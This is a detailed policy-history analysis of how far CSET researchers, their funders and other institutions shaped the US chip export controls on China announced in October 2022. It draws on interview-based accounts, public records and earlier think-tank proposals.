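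CSET's former researchers were well placed to bring the controls to the president for a decision and to keep the departments working on them afterwards. They could not adopt the controls themselves, because the president decides whether to go ahead with a measure this large.

### CSET researchers at the Commerce Department

Emily Weinstein, who studied Chinese technology transfer at CSET, is the clearest case of a move to BIS. She was still a CSET research fellow on 12 December 2022, when Nelson (2022) interviewed her for *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on the PRC* about the likely effects of the October 2022 controls. CSET's *Emily S. Weinstein* lists among her publications comments on an executive order of 9 August 2023, so she joined BIS at least ten months after the controls began. She went on loan from CSET as a senior adviser and worked for both the assistant secretary for export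 administration and the under secretary. She therefore had no part in the original rule as an official, though she may have influenced later revisions.

Will Hunt, lead author of CSET's 2021 study of Chinese equipment makers, also went to Commerce on loan. In August 2022 CSET still described him as one of its analysts. He then joined the CHIPS Office, according to CSET's *Will Hunt*. That office distributes subsidies for American chip production and is separate from BIS. Its leaders took up their posts only in September 2022, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS for America Leadership* (2022) named the people who would manage the $50 billion programme. Even if Hunt started before the controls were issued on 7 October, he was in a new office and his job was not export controls.

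Khan's move to Commerce may have been more important. He was a senior adviser to the secretary by 13 December 2023, when he testified to a House committee (Khan 2023, *Statement of Saif Khan*). According to IFP's *Saif Khan*, he became the secretary's principal adviser on AI policy. The secretary oversees BIS, so this job put him closer to rule-writing than his NSC post had. He probably moved too late to affect the 2022 controls, but BIS issued several more rounds of controls before Biden left office.

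Estevez now sits on CSET's advisory board, which he joined after leaving government. He evidently thinks well of the centre, but the appointment is not a sign that CSET guided him in 2022.

### McGuire and Wolf

Chris McGuire, who helped lead the White House work on chokepoints, came from the State Department and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), where he led research, rather than from CSET. The Wire China nonetheless lists him with Buchanan, Chhabra, Khan and Matheny "and other CSET alumni" who had joined the administration by 2021. According to the Belfer Center's *Alumni Serving Nation*, he became an NSC director for technology and national security after leaving NSCAI. Khan and Buchanan had the same title.

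The NSCAI had its own research programme and recommended its own export controls, so counting McGuire as a product of CSET credits the centre with work that Congress paid for. The mistake has some basis, since Matheny was one of the NSCAI's commissioners and would have known its staff.

Kevin Wolf, a lawyer, joined CSET after working in government. He was assistant secretary of commerce for export administration under President Obama and was in charge of much of the licensing system. He brought the expertise he had gained there to CSET years later, and by July 2022 he was a non-resident senior fellow at the centre, according to CSET (2022). He was a private citizen when the October rule came out, and CSET's newsletter recommended an interview in which he explained it.

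### The criticism of funded access

Critics have argued that CSET's funding bought its donor a say in government policy. The Washington Examiner published the most detailed version of this argument in April 2026, drawing on documents about Buchanan's appointment that it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny had brought Buchanan in under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities, think tanks and other outside organizations. These specialists usually stay on their home institution's payroll.

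The Examiner linked CSET to the AI developer Anthropic through Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, which supplied almost all of CSET's money. He was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, at about the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep export controls on chips. Senator Ted Cruz had made a broader complaint in 2024, in letters to federal agencies that named Moskovitz. He wrote that there were reasonable concerns that borrowed AI experts were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations’ funders".

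Buchanan replied that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had taken orders only from the president and his senior aides. He pointed out that Congress had passed the law to bring technical academics into government, and that President Trump had also used it to hire AI experts. The Examiner also sought comment from Matheny through the RAND Corporation, the research organisation he now heads, but printed none. The Examiner acknowledged that ties to CSET did not mean that the centre or its donors had dictated anyone's opinions.

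The documents cover how Buchanan was hired and paid, so they are weak support for the headline's claim that a nonprofit had "shaped" Biden's AI policy. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month. The link to Anthropic can't explain the chip controls, because CSET's researchers were already calling for equipment controls in April 2020, before Anthropic existed.

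A more modest criticism, which is harder to answer, is that donors can leave researchers entirely free and still affect policy by choosing whom to support. This gives the preferences of rich people more weight in Washington than those of others. Open Philanthropy did not set out to fund chip controls when it made its founding grant in 2019, but by the time of its August 2021 grant, CSET had published several papers recommending them. Matheny had left five months before that grant, and Open Philanthropy had once warned that it would have to reconsider its support if he did. Still, the 2021 grant came too late to fund the research that Khan and his colleagues had already published, or to help Chhabra and Matheny get jobs in the White House.

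The same criticism extends to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government and think tanks. A co-founder and a senior director of Horizon had worked at CSET, and Open Philanthropy provided Horizon's first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. One Horizon fellow, a data scientist, worked on export controls at BIS. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies in which their funder has a stake.

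This complaint is stronger than the one about Buchanan, because Horizon can pay its fellows' salaries while they work for the government. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen fellows for ideology, and leaves their work to their host offices. The Daily Caller News Foundation quoted Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, as saying the funder "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". No critic has connected a Horizon fellow to the October 2022 rule.

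### Later careers

The Examiner's article on Anthropic did not mention Chhabra, though his later career fits its argument better than Buchanan's does. After leaving the White House in 2025, he became Anthropic's head of national security policy, and he is also a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra, Distinguished Visiting Fellow, Hoover Institution* (2026). In *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, a September 2025 interview published by Schneider, he still defended the controls and wanted the government to tighten those on machine components and servicing. In March 2021, CSET's researchers had asked for controls on components.

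Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping chips from Chinese competitors, so Chhabra now works for a company that benefits from a policy he worked on. That is a fair reason to treat his current arguments with some care. It is weak evidence about his motives in 2022, since he had supported such controls before he entered government and joined Anthropic only after he left. Anthropic may well have hired him because of his views.

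The others mostly stayed in policy research. Matheny became president of RAND. According to the Examiner's article on Horizon, he said at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls". He was talking to his own staff about their work, so he may have overstated its influence to encourage them. Buchanan teaches at Johns Hopkins University, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*. Khan is a fellow at IFP, a think tank, where he works on whether the United States should sell Nvidia's newer chips to China. Weinstein directs the technology team at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional body, according to its *Emily Weinstein*.

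### What CSET added to their careers

Their earlier careers suggest that neither Matheny nor Chhabra needed CSET to reach the White House. Matheny had run the intelligence agencies' research organisation, and Congress had appointed him to the NSCAI in 2018, the year before CSET opened, according to his ARLIS biography. He would have been a plausible candidate for a senior technology post without founding a think tank. Chhabra had already served on the NSC staff. CSET may have changed what the two men wanted to do in the White House, but a list of posts and dates cannot show which views they formed at CSET and which they already held.

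Khan is the exception, since it is hard to see how he would have joined the NSC without his work at CSET. According to CSET's profile *Saif Khan*, he had degrees in physics and law and had spent ten years as an intellectual property lawyer, at a law firm and at technology companies including Hewlett-Packard. At CSET he became an authority on the chip supply chain, and he was the main author of the proposals that the rule most resembles. But he entered government as a director, two levels below Matheny, and had to persuade his superiors and several departments before any of his recommendations could become policy.

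## How participants describe the decision

Former CSET researchers in the White House could propose chip controls, but the departments had to work out the terms and President Biden had to approve them. Two accounts based on interviews describe this process. The Wire China spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials from the Biden administration and both Trump administrations, many of them anonymously, for its September 2025 article. Chivvis and Hsia interviewed 33 former Biden officials for a history of Biden's China policy, which the Carnegie Endowment published in March 2026.

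Chivvis and Hsia cite only five of those 33 interviews in their endnotes on the export controls. Two of the five, with former White House officials on 2 and 3 September 2025, support most of the story. The opponents' case comes from one former senior Treasury official. Chivvis and Hsia also rely on The Wire China for some points, including CSET's early work on controls, so their account does not independently confirm those points. The two accounts may also share sources, because few people knew about the plan.

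Two sources from September 2022 help check participants' recollections from three years later. Chhabra discussed the policy at the Brookings Institution on 30 September, a week before the rule came out. *Running Target*, a note published by the research firm Rhodium Group in the weeks between Sullivan's speech and the rule, lists the public steps taken that summer.

### The sequence of decisions

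The table combines the two interview-based accounts with the public record.

| Date | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Transition, before 20 January 2021 | Incoming officials receive instructions to work on equipment controls | Reported by The Wire China without a named source |
| Summer 2021 | Cabinet-level officials approve a technology strategy paper | One former senior White House official |
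| Late 2021 | A first plan for the controls is ready | The same official |
| December 2021 | Sullivan compares the China plan with possible measures against Russia | Two anonymous people |
| By early 2022 | Biden approves the controls | Reported by The Wire China without a named source |
| 2 August 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | Public event |
| 26 August 2022 | The government tells Nvidia that its best AI chips need licences | Company filing |
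| 16 September 2022 | Sullivan announces the aim of the largest possible lead | Public speech |
| 7 October 2022 | BIS announces the rule | Public record |

The instructions given during the transition matter most for judging CSET's role, because they may show what Biden's team wanted before it hired CSET's researchers. The Wire China reports that Buchanan, Chhabra, Khan, Matheny, McGuire and others received them, but this cannot be true of the whole group. Khan was still at CSET in March 2021, the month Matheny's appointment became public. Chhabra is the most likely recipient among the CSET researchers, because the transition team announced his appointment on 8 January.

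The article does not name the person who gave the instructions. If it was Sullivan or another senior adviser, Biden's team had picked chipmaking equipment as a target before most of the CSET group arrived, which would weaken the idea that the group brought the policy with it. But CSET had published its case for equipment controls in April 2020, so the adviser could have taken the idea from CSET's papers or from Chhabra.

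Senior White House officials took up their posts much sooner than department officials who needed Senate confirmation, which gave the NSC staff a head start on the departments. Chivvis and Hsia found that some agencies complained about how much of China policy the White House controlled. By the summer of 2021 Chhabra's office had set out its approach in an internal strategy paper, which the NSC's cabinet-level Principals Committee approved.

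One story supports the claim that a plan existed by late 2021. Two people told The Wire China that, at a Christmas party that year, Sullivan asked why the United States would not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China, meaning use the foreign direct product rule. The United States used that rule against Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. If the story is accurate, officials had chosen one of the most far-reaching parts of the October rule about ten months before they announced it.

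The accounts are less consistent about Biden's decision. According to The Wire China, he had approved the controls by early 2022, so most of the delay came after his approval. Chivvis and Hsia give no date, but write that interdepartmental disputes and industry lobbying slowed a final decision. Biden may have approved the controls in principle early in the year and left the departments to argue about their extent. The Wire China's report that he told his staff to continue, but to "use a scalpel", fits that reading.

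The timing of the decision affects what CSET's former researchers could have contributed. Matheny left the White House in June 2022, so he was there if Biden settled the matter in the winter, but he may have missed the important choices if they came in the late summer.

### From equipment to chips

According to The Wire China, the original instructions covered only chipmaking equipment. Officials later extended the plan to AI chips and added the foreign direct product rule so that companies in other countries could not supply them either. Neither account includes the date of this extension or the name of the person who proposed it. If the Christmas party story is right, the extension probably happened before the end of 2021.

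According to Chivvis and Hsia, the NSC's technology staff assumed that AI systems would improve exponentially as developers used more computing power. They therefore expected a restriction at what one official called "the start of the scaling curve" to have a large effect later. Equipment controls work slowly because a fab can keep using the machines it has, and its customers can import chips in the meantime. Someone who expected AI to advance quickly therefore had a strong reason to restrict chips as well, and soon.

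In reaching this view, the staff used CSET's work but also worked with the Pentagon and the White House science office, and had informal contacts with the leading AI companies. The Pentagon was worried that China's armed forces were catching up, and wanted to deny them the most advanced processors. The AI companies knew more than any think tank about how much computing power their next systems would need, so they may have been at least as important as CSET as a source for the assumption about scaling.

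The extension to chips also departed from CSET's published advice. Khan had recommended selling AI chips to ordinary civilian buyers, yet The Wire China describes him as having "helped design" the controls that ended those sales. He could have changed his mind, lost the argument, or accepted a chip ban to get the equipment controls. The two accounts don't indicate which, and this is their most serious gap on the question of CSET's influence.

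The Wire China's summary describes Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan as co-authors of reports urging the United States and its allies to "double down" on controlling chips and chipmaking equipment. CSET's main papers on the subject, however, were by Khan, Flynn and Hunt. Someone who knew CSET's work only from this article could easily mistake the chip ban for the centre's proposal.

### Why officials gave up the two-generation lead

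Sullivan announced the change of aim on 16 September 2022, at a Special Competitive Studies Project technology summit in Washington. He said the United States had used a "sliding scale" that kept it a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in certain technologies. He now wanted the largest possible lead in "foundational" technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips. Steinfeld (2025) quotes another passage, in which Sullivan said that export controls could become "a new strategic asset" that would "degrade" adversaries' "battlefield capabilities" over time.

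Officials called the old policy "n minus 2", where n is the newest generation of chips. Its limit rose as technology improved, so a rival could always buy chips from two generations back. Under a fixed limit, the gap between the chips a rival can buy and the newest ones grows as technology improves.

Suppose each generation doubles a chip's computing power. Under the sliding scale, a Chinese company always has chips a quarter as powerful as the best, and can match an American rival by buying four times as many. Under a fixed limit, it needs 32 times as many after five generations. McGuire described the approach similarly in *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a ChinaTalk interview from autumn 2025, saying that if the government does not loosen the controls, "the gains will compound over time".

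The argument depends on developers being able to combine many weaker chips, as Biden officials expected China to do. If that were impossible, a two-generation gap would have been a serious handicap by itself, and the sliding scale might have been enough. McGuire said the government's 2024 analysis assumed China could link its chips without any loss of performance.

Chivvis and Hsia cite an interview and CSET's 2020 paper *AI Chips* for this argument. The paper may have helped officials see how computing power depends on the type and number of chips. But Khan took its cost model to suggest that the expense of older chips would hold China back, and the officials who dropped the sliding scale were less confident of that.

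In September 2025, Chhabra told Schneider that CoCom, the Western allies' export control committee during the Cold War, never meant to let the Soviet Union stay two generations behind. He said that idea became popular only after the Soviet collapse, when the United States no longer had a major rival preparing to fight it. This history explains why officials were willing to abandon the policy. They thought it would fail for computing in particular because older chips could be combined.

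Recollections given in 2025 could exaggerate how much officials thought about AI in 2022, because ChatGPT appeared only after the rule. Chhabra's remarks from the time suggest that any exaggeration is small. At Brookings he spoke of the need "to extend absolute advantage". He said the restrictions on Nvidia combined computing power with the speed of links between chips, and he mentioned large language models as well as weapons development.

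### The dispute between departments

Officials agreed that some controls were necessary but disagreed about how far the controls should go and whether they would work. According to Chivvis and Hsia, the NSC, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Energy disagreed with the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative, the office that negotiates trade agreements. The Treasury objected most.

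Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, preferred to keep China dependent on American technology for longer. Their department doubted that the United States could slow China much. It expected a ban to push Beijing into building its own chip industry, which might leave China nearly as capable as before and no longer in need of American suppliers. Keeping American technology in China's AI systems would also give the United States more leverage in future AI negotiations. The former Treasury official denied that this position came from trust in Beijing, which had a record of stealing intellectual property and breaking its word.

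The NSC replied that China's dependence would not last, whatever the United States did. Xi Jinping was already trying to replace foreign chips and software, it argued, so continued sales would only help the Chinese military and Chinese hackers build AI models sooner. Chhabra made the same argument to Schneider three years later. He said that in one industry after another, China had bought a product until it could make it, then pushed out the foreign supplier and competed for the world market. He challenged people to name a sector in which keeping China "addicted to the technology" had worked.

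Much of the disagreement was about how China would behave if sales continued. If Beijing would put the same effort into its own chips either way, sales would bring the United States revenue and a few years of influence but speed up Chinese progress in AI. If sales weakened that effort by giving Chinese companies a reason to ignore inferior domestic chips, a ban would use up American leverage early. Chhabra's examples are evidence against permanent dependence, but the Treasury argued only for prolonging it. Even in industries that China eventually took over, it may have depended on foreign firms for a decade or more.

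On AI chips, the Treasury's position was closer to CSET's papers than the NSC's was. Khan and Flynn's 2020 paper had China's "dependence" in its title, and Flynn's example of a chip ban that backfired would have supported the Treasury's case. But CSET wanted to secure that dependence by withholding equipment, and neither account records what the Treasury thought about equipment controls alone.

There is less evidence for Commerce's position. Chivvis and Hsia write that Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, shared the Treasury's outlook, and cite a former White House official and The Wire China. But The Wire China's example comes from the debate over the October 2023 update, when Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip about as good as its A800, a version of the A100 modified to fit under the 2022 limits. The other departments and the White House rejected this. The only source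 they cite for Raimondo's opposition in 2022 is therefore the former White House official, who was on the winning side. Alan Estevez, whom she had chosen to run BIS, defended the rule in public.

Biden sided with the NSC. According to two former White House officials, he thought it was common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. The Wire China's sources recall him telling staff to be "surgical" about the controls. Four people recall a more aggressive instruction about economic and technological competition with China in general: "Go for the jugular." Staff could have cited him in support of either a broad rule or a narrow one.

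Chivvis and Hsia say that the dispute and corporate lobbying led to a more cautious rollout, with yearly updates. The timing of the lobbying is unclear. A former White House official told them that companies such as Nvidia ran a "scorched-earth campaign", but The Wire China reports that the 2022 controls caught Nvidia off guard, and officials had kept the scale of their plans secret. Companies probably did much of this lobbying after October 2022, once they had seen the rules. Officials had consulted some firms earlier, since Chhabra said at Brookings that certain companies strongly supported the controls.

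The accounts also differ on how the equipment makers viewed the controls. Chivvis and Hsia describe them as generally more supportive than the chip companies because they sold less to China. The Wire China reports that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research complained that the rules were helping foreign rivals, and sent many letters to Congress and federal agencies. One person familiar with the talks said these firms had cooperated just enough to persuade officials to choose narrow, targeted rules. If so, the White House may have mistaken this tactical cooperation for support.

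### From Pelosi's visit to the rule

Pelosi's visit to Taiwan on 2 August 2022 affected the timing of the controls more than their content. China responded by firing missiles into the waters around Taiwan and sending almost 200 aircraft into the island's air defence zone within a week. A former official told The Wire China that this created an "enabling environment" and that "steps that were well under way became all the more urgent". An official told Chivvis and Hsia that China's reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". The wording is so similar that both quotations may come from the same person.

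Neither account explains what the reaction enabled. NSC officials had expected the controls to damage relations with China, and may have thought they would do less harm once relations were bad. The exercises may also have made it harder for the Treasury to argue for patience. The plan already existed, however. The former official told The Wire China that the controls were not a direct response to the exercises, and nine weeks would have been a very short time to write such a detailed rule from scratch.

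The government acted on chips first. On 26 August, it notified Nvidia privately that the A100 and H100 required licences, and Nvidia disclosed this to investors on 31 August. A private letter to a company can take effect immediately, which suited officials who wanted to stop sales of the H100 before they began. The letter also made a public rule predictable. According to Rhodium Group, Reuters reported on 11 September that Commerce would put the chip restrictions into a regulation and add limits on equipment for logic chips below 14 nm.

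Gregory Allen wrote for CSIS that the partial disclosure had caused confusion and brought the administration weeks of criticism. Chhabra told his Brookings audience that such letters usually come before a public rule, and that officials would have more to say "relatively soon". He had discussed the subject with an important ally on a call that began at 6.30 that morning.

By then, outsiders could have guessed much of the rule. Rhodium Group inferred from the leaks and Sullivan's speech that the White House wanted to freeze Chinese logic chips at 14 nm. It also warned that BIS could restrict Americans' support for Chinese technology, which CSET had not proposed. Export control specialists evidently knew about these options without CSET's help.

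Rhodium Group suggested another reason for the timing, that the White House wanted to get ahead of the Republicans on China before the November 2022 congressional elections. The two later accounts do not give the elections as a reason. Former officials would be reluctant to volunteer that motive, so its absence is only weak evidence against it, but the arrival of the H100 and the slow talks with allies would explain an autumn rule without it.

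Estevez said that month, "We had the rule ready and we decided to execute it." In December, Rasser and Wolf (2022) judged in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* that the administration had got the scope, scale and timing right despite some flaws. Kevin Wolf was a CSET fellow, so at least one person at the centre approved of the rule, although Khan had advised the United States to wait for its allies and it had not done so.

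McGuire, who helped to write the rule, is more critical of it. He told ChinaTalk that the 2022 controls contained "big fundamental errors", some of which arose because the technology changed while officials were working. He said that he and his colleagues had tried to close other loopholes, but American companies' objections or negotiations with allies got in the way. He is more believable for admitting errors than a witness who only praises his own work, though he also places much of the blame elsewhere. He describes a series of compromises, which is hard to reconcile with any claim that a small group of officials obtained exactly the rule it wanted.

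### What participants say about CSET

The strongest praise for CSET comes from Allen, who told The Wire China that the centre and the NSCAI, which he credited equally, were the two most influential institutions outside government. The Wire China had introduced him in an earlier interview as one of the most influential analysts of the chip controls in Washington. But he was comparing CSET only with other outside institutions, and it could lead that group while having much less influence than the Pentagon or the president's own advisers.

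McGuire led research at that commission, and he describes the idea as arising without CSET's help. "We realized we had a chokepoint in the semiconductor supply chain," he told The Wire China, adding that the Trump administration had shown the government had the legal tools to use it. His "we" may include Matheny, who sat on the commission while he ran CSET.

McGuire and Chhabra led assessments of chokepoints at the White House, which also involved the NSC's international economics staff, so the government did not simply adopt CSET's list. CSET may still have influenced the assessments, because one of the two leaders had come from the centre and Khan, who had compiled its list, joined the same staff during 2021. Chivvis and Hsia's account of this work names Matheny, Chhabra and McGuire but not Khan, so it is unclear how much of the assessment was his.

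Chivvis and Hsia's most specific claim about CSET's research is that it helped answer the objection that China would simply learn to make its own chips. They write that research by CSET and the NSCAI showed this would be very hard, above all because China lacked the expertise to build the equipment. The research would have been useful to the NSC because the Treasury was making the same objection inside the government. They cite a former White House official, The Wire China and a 2020 article by Flynn, but don't describe any meeting at which someone used a CSET paper to win the argument.

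Chhabra's public remarks also resemble CSET's advice. At Brookings he said that it made no sense to restrict a technology that China could quickly copy or that a company in another country would sell instead. Khan had set the same two conditions in January 2021. Any competent export control official would recognise them, and Estevez accepted the point about foreign suppliers too. Still, Chhabra was using this reasoning a week before the United States acted alone.

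Several former officials remember Chhabra mainly as an organiser. They told The Wire China that he got Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to cooperate. A former Commerce official said that he "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in" and that his group had stretched the existing law "as far as it could go". This praise is somewhat more credible because Commerce had been on the other side, although one former official cannot speak for the whole department.

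Chhabra credited Matt Pottinger, who had worked on China at Trump's NSC, and said he had inherited the work of Pottinger's team. So if Chhabra arrived with a clear purpose, it may not have come from CSET. But he also has reason to share credit with a Republican, since he is defending the controls during a Republican administration and takes pride in their bipartisan support.

Other witnesses have similar reasons to be selective. Most of the interviews took place in late summer 2025, just after President Trump had allowed Nvidia to resume some chip sales to China. McGuire, Khan and Chhabra were all arguing publicly for strict controls, so they had reason to present the original decision as careful and far-sighted. But McGuire had been a career official for more than a decade, according to CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*, so he had less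 reason than a political appointee to defend Biden. Former Treasury officials could point to China's growing chip industry as proof that they had been right.

The participants have little to gain by crediting CSET. Officials usually prefer to describe a policy as their own work, and by 2025 CSET's former researchers had also faced criticism over the centre's funding. The participants may therefore have given its papers too little credit.

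Chhabra's comments to Schneider come closest to explaining what the CSET group added. He said it mattered to have people at the White House whose whole job was technology competition with China, because otherwise trade and diplomatic interests would prevail. That is a reason to have the office, but another appointee could have filled it. He added that people with both technical depth and the ability to work in government were hard to find. Khan, who had learned the subject at CSET, was one of them.

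## Other causes of the controls

By the time CSET published its first paper on chip controls in December 2019, the United States had already forced one Chinese chipmaker out of production, blacklisted Huawei and pressed the Netherlands to withhold an EUV machine. Over the next 16 months, other institutes, a national commission and members of Congress made their own proposals. CSET's contribution to the October 2022 rule depends on how much of the rule these efforts would have produced anyway.

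The idea of controlling the means of production is older than any of them. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of Cold War export controls, American officials in the 1970s shifted their focus from finished goods, such as computers, to the know-how needed to design and make them. They were following the Bucy Report of 1976, which became the basis for a Defense Department list of critical technologies.

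For a long time officials did not apply this thinking to Chinese chipmaking. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes a policy before 2018 that let firms throughout the chip supply chain sell to Chinese customers. In January 2017, President Obama's science advisers warned about China's chip industry but doubted that restrictions would achieve much. In a passage Electronic Design quoted, they wrote that policy could slow the diffusion of technology but "cannot stop the spread".

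### Measures of the first Trump administration

In 2018, the year before CSET opened, BIS put the memory maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List over the alleged theft of trade secrets from the American firm Micron. As Khan recounted in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (2020), staff from Applied Materials "packed up and left" the company's new fab on the day of the announcement. Engineers from KLA, Lam Research and ASML soon left too. ASML is Dutch, but Khan suggested it complied because its scanners were of little use without the American machines. Executives at Japanese toolmakers said they would not sell to listed Chinese firms either, out of fairness and to avoid an American backlash.

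The case showed officials that a fab could fail quickly once its suppliers withdrew, and that foreign suppliers might follow the United States without a formal agreement. These lessons fit two parts of the October 2022 rule that CSET had not recommended, the limits on American staff and the decision to act before the allies did. The link is inferred from the order of events, but the precedent was well known, and Khan and Flynn used it in their argument for equipment controls.

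Huawei's listing in 2019 was less successful. Gregory Allen told The Wire China that it was "a humbling experience" for the administration, which had promised far more pain than it inflicted. The control did not cover chips made abroad. Bown pointed out in *The Missing Chips* (2021) that Huawei could also replace some American chips with Japanese, South Korean or European ones.

The listing worked better on design software, which American firms sell directly to Chinese customers. Synopsys stopped sending Huawei updates, and a representative of Empyrean, China's best design software firm, said it could not help. He compared the request to asking a car company for aeroplanes or rockets. But Huawei could still have TSMC make the chips it had already designed.

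In mid-2020 the administration closed that gap with the foreign direct product rule. Bown described it as an ultimatum to TSMC and Samsung, which had to stop selling to Huawei or lose access to American tools. Officials had learned that they could withhold American chipmaking equipment from Chinese fabs and also use it to control what other foreign fabs sold. Bown expected this power to fade, because the ultimatum gave TSMC and Samsung a reason to buy from Tokyo Electron or ASML instead. In July 2021 he argued that broad, unilateral controls were not a viable long-term strategy and recommended tighter limits on fewer technologies. Within months, White House officials were planning to use the same rule against China much more widely.

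The campaign to keep EUV machines from China also began before CSET's first paper. SMIC had ordered one from ASML. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reported in January 2020 that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had lobbied the Dutch government, and that White House officials had shown the prime minister a classified intelligence report. According to eeNews Europe's *US lobbied hard to deny China EUV lithography*, the prime minister received the report in July 2019. ASML's export licence had expired on 30 June, and the Dutch did not renew it within the usual eight weeks. American parts made up less than 25 per cent of the machine, too little to give the United States legal authority over the sale, so it had to rely on persuasion.

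CSET therefore cannot have given the government the idea of keeping the best scanners from China. Khan's papers extended the argument to immersion scanners and to many other machines that Chinese fabs were still buying. Officials also learned from the Dutch case that another country controlled the most important chokepoint, which may be one reason the October 2022 rule relied on machines that American firms made.

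The last target was SMIC. In September 2020, BIS told American companies that they needed licences to sell it certain technology because of the risk of military use. *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security* (Layton, 2020) cited research by the China analyst James Mulvenon and colleagues, who found that Chinese military researchers were using SMIC's chips and manufacturing processes. Some observers thought that the September measure left SMIC "a way out" if it could show that it had no military ties. That December, BIS added SMIC to the Entity List, which gave officials an example of a node-based control on a Chinese fab and of how little such a control restricts when its definition is narrow.

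The Trump measures all named particular companies. The October 2022 rule covered every advanced fab in China, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* treats this move from single firms to the whole industry as the main change under Biden. None of the Trump measures stopped American firms from selling AI chips to ordinary Chinese buyers. When Khan reviewed the existing controls in October 2020, GPUs were not on the control list.

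### The commission's recommendations

The NSCAI, the congressional commission on AI, issued its final report in March 2021. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) asked the Commerce and State Departments to agree with the Netherlands and Japan on a presumption of denial for exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. It named EUV and immersion scanners, and components such as light sources and mirrors. It added that if these controls failed to slow China, the United States could consider others, for example on tools that etch one layer of atoms at a time.

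This is very close to what Khan had proposed two months earlier, and the commission's endnotes cite his brief twice, once for what each type of scanner can make and once for the additional chokepoints. The commission also said immersion scanners can produce chips at 16 nm and below. An official who had never read Khan's brief could have seen the 16 nm figure in the commission's work, though the commission used it to describe machines and did not propose it as a limit for fabs.

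Some of the commission's evidence came from outside CSET. It took its estimate that China bought 29 per cent of the world's imported chipmaking equipment from a July 2019 paper by John Verwey, published five months before Khan's first memo. But Matheny belonged to both the commission and CSET, so the commission's support for equipment controls is partly CSET's own argument, backed by the authority of Congress.

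The commission's recommendations on finished chips were far more cautious than the October 2022 rule. It warned that sweeping controls on general-purpose chips could damage American industry enough to leave the United States worse off. It wanted sellers of AI chips above a performance threshold to certify that Chinese buyers would not use the chips for human rights abuses such as mass surveillance, and to report their sales to BIS every quarter. Khan had suggested a similar reporting scheme, perhaps also quarterly.

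The commission also wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China. This would have made a longstanding practice of export regulators official policy, according to *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, a Reuters report in The Financial Express. Sullivan abandoned the two-generation aim 18 months later.

Chris McGuire, who led the commission's research, later helped write the much stricter rule. Like Khan, he had worked on published recommendations that would have left most AI chip sales alone, then went into government and helped end those sales. Either man may privately have wanted stricter controls than his institution recommended. But both moved in the same direction, which suggests that something they encountered in government, such as the Pentagon's concerns or AI companies' forecasts, mattered more for the chip ban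 than their earlier research.

### Other institutes in 2020

CSET was one of several institutes writing about chip controls in 2020. Like Khan and Flynn's paper, published the same month, CNAS's *Countering China's Technonationalism* (2020) pointed out that China depended on foreign equipment to build fabs and that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held 90 per cent of the market.

James Lewis's *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China*, published by CSIS in May 2020, called chipmaking equipment a "chokepoint" and proposed blocking its export to Chinese companies while allowing sales to American and Japanese fabs in China. Lewis saw little risk that a foreign-owned fab would pass on its machines, and said that more than 20 years of sales to American fabs there had produced no cases of diversion. BIS made a similar distinction between Chinese-owned and foreign-owned fabs in October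 2022. Lewis did not mention CSET, and cited Fujian Jinhua as his precedent. He may have read CSET's earlier papers, but he had followed technology exports long enough to reach the same view without them.

Lewis opposed new restrictions on what he called commodity chips, because they would push Chinese customers towards domestic suppliers. He classed AI chips as specialised, so his argument did not clearly rule out controls on them. He also saw that TSMC weakened any American ban, since Chinese firms could design replacements and have them made in Taiwan. He wrote that the United States could stop this by controlling what foreign fabs made with American equipment, but that doing so would be politically difficult for Taiwan and very damaging to TSMC.

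The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, was more sceptical. In *An Allied Approach to Semiconductor Leadership*, Ezell (2020) argued that the United States should avoid unilateral controls and work with the other countries that produce chips. He said the country should control a new technology only while American firms were its sole suppliers. Khan set a similar condition in his brief four months later.

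Layton's survey compared papers from ten organisations. She placed five of them, including ITIF and two industry associations, in a group that opposed new restrictions, although ITIF accepted controls that allies applied together. She put CSET, CSIS and Obama's science advisers in a middle group, which wanted to limit equipment sales while keeping most of the trade. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) and the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR) wanted the United States to disengage from China in technology. AEI's Derek Scissors went furthest, calling in July 2020 for an end to all semiconductor trade between the two countries.

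CSET was therefore not among the most hawkish participants in the debate, and a larger, older institute already supported equipment controls. But CSET's papers were more detailed than Lewis's short essay, which offered little beyond the general principle. Layton's summary of CSET's proposals listed nine kinds of machine to control and the countries that made most of them, which an official could use when drafting a rule.

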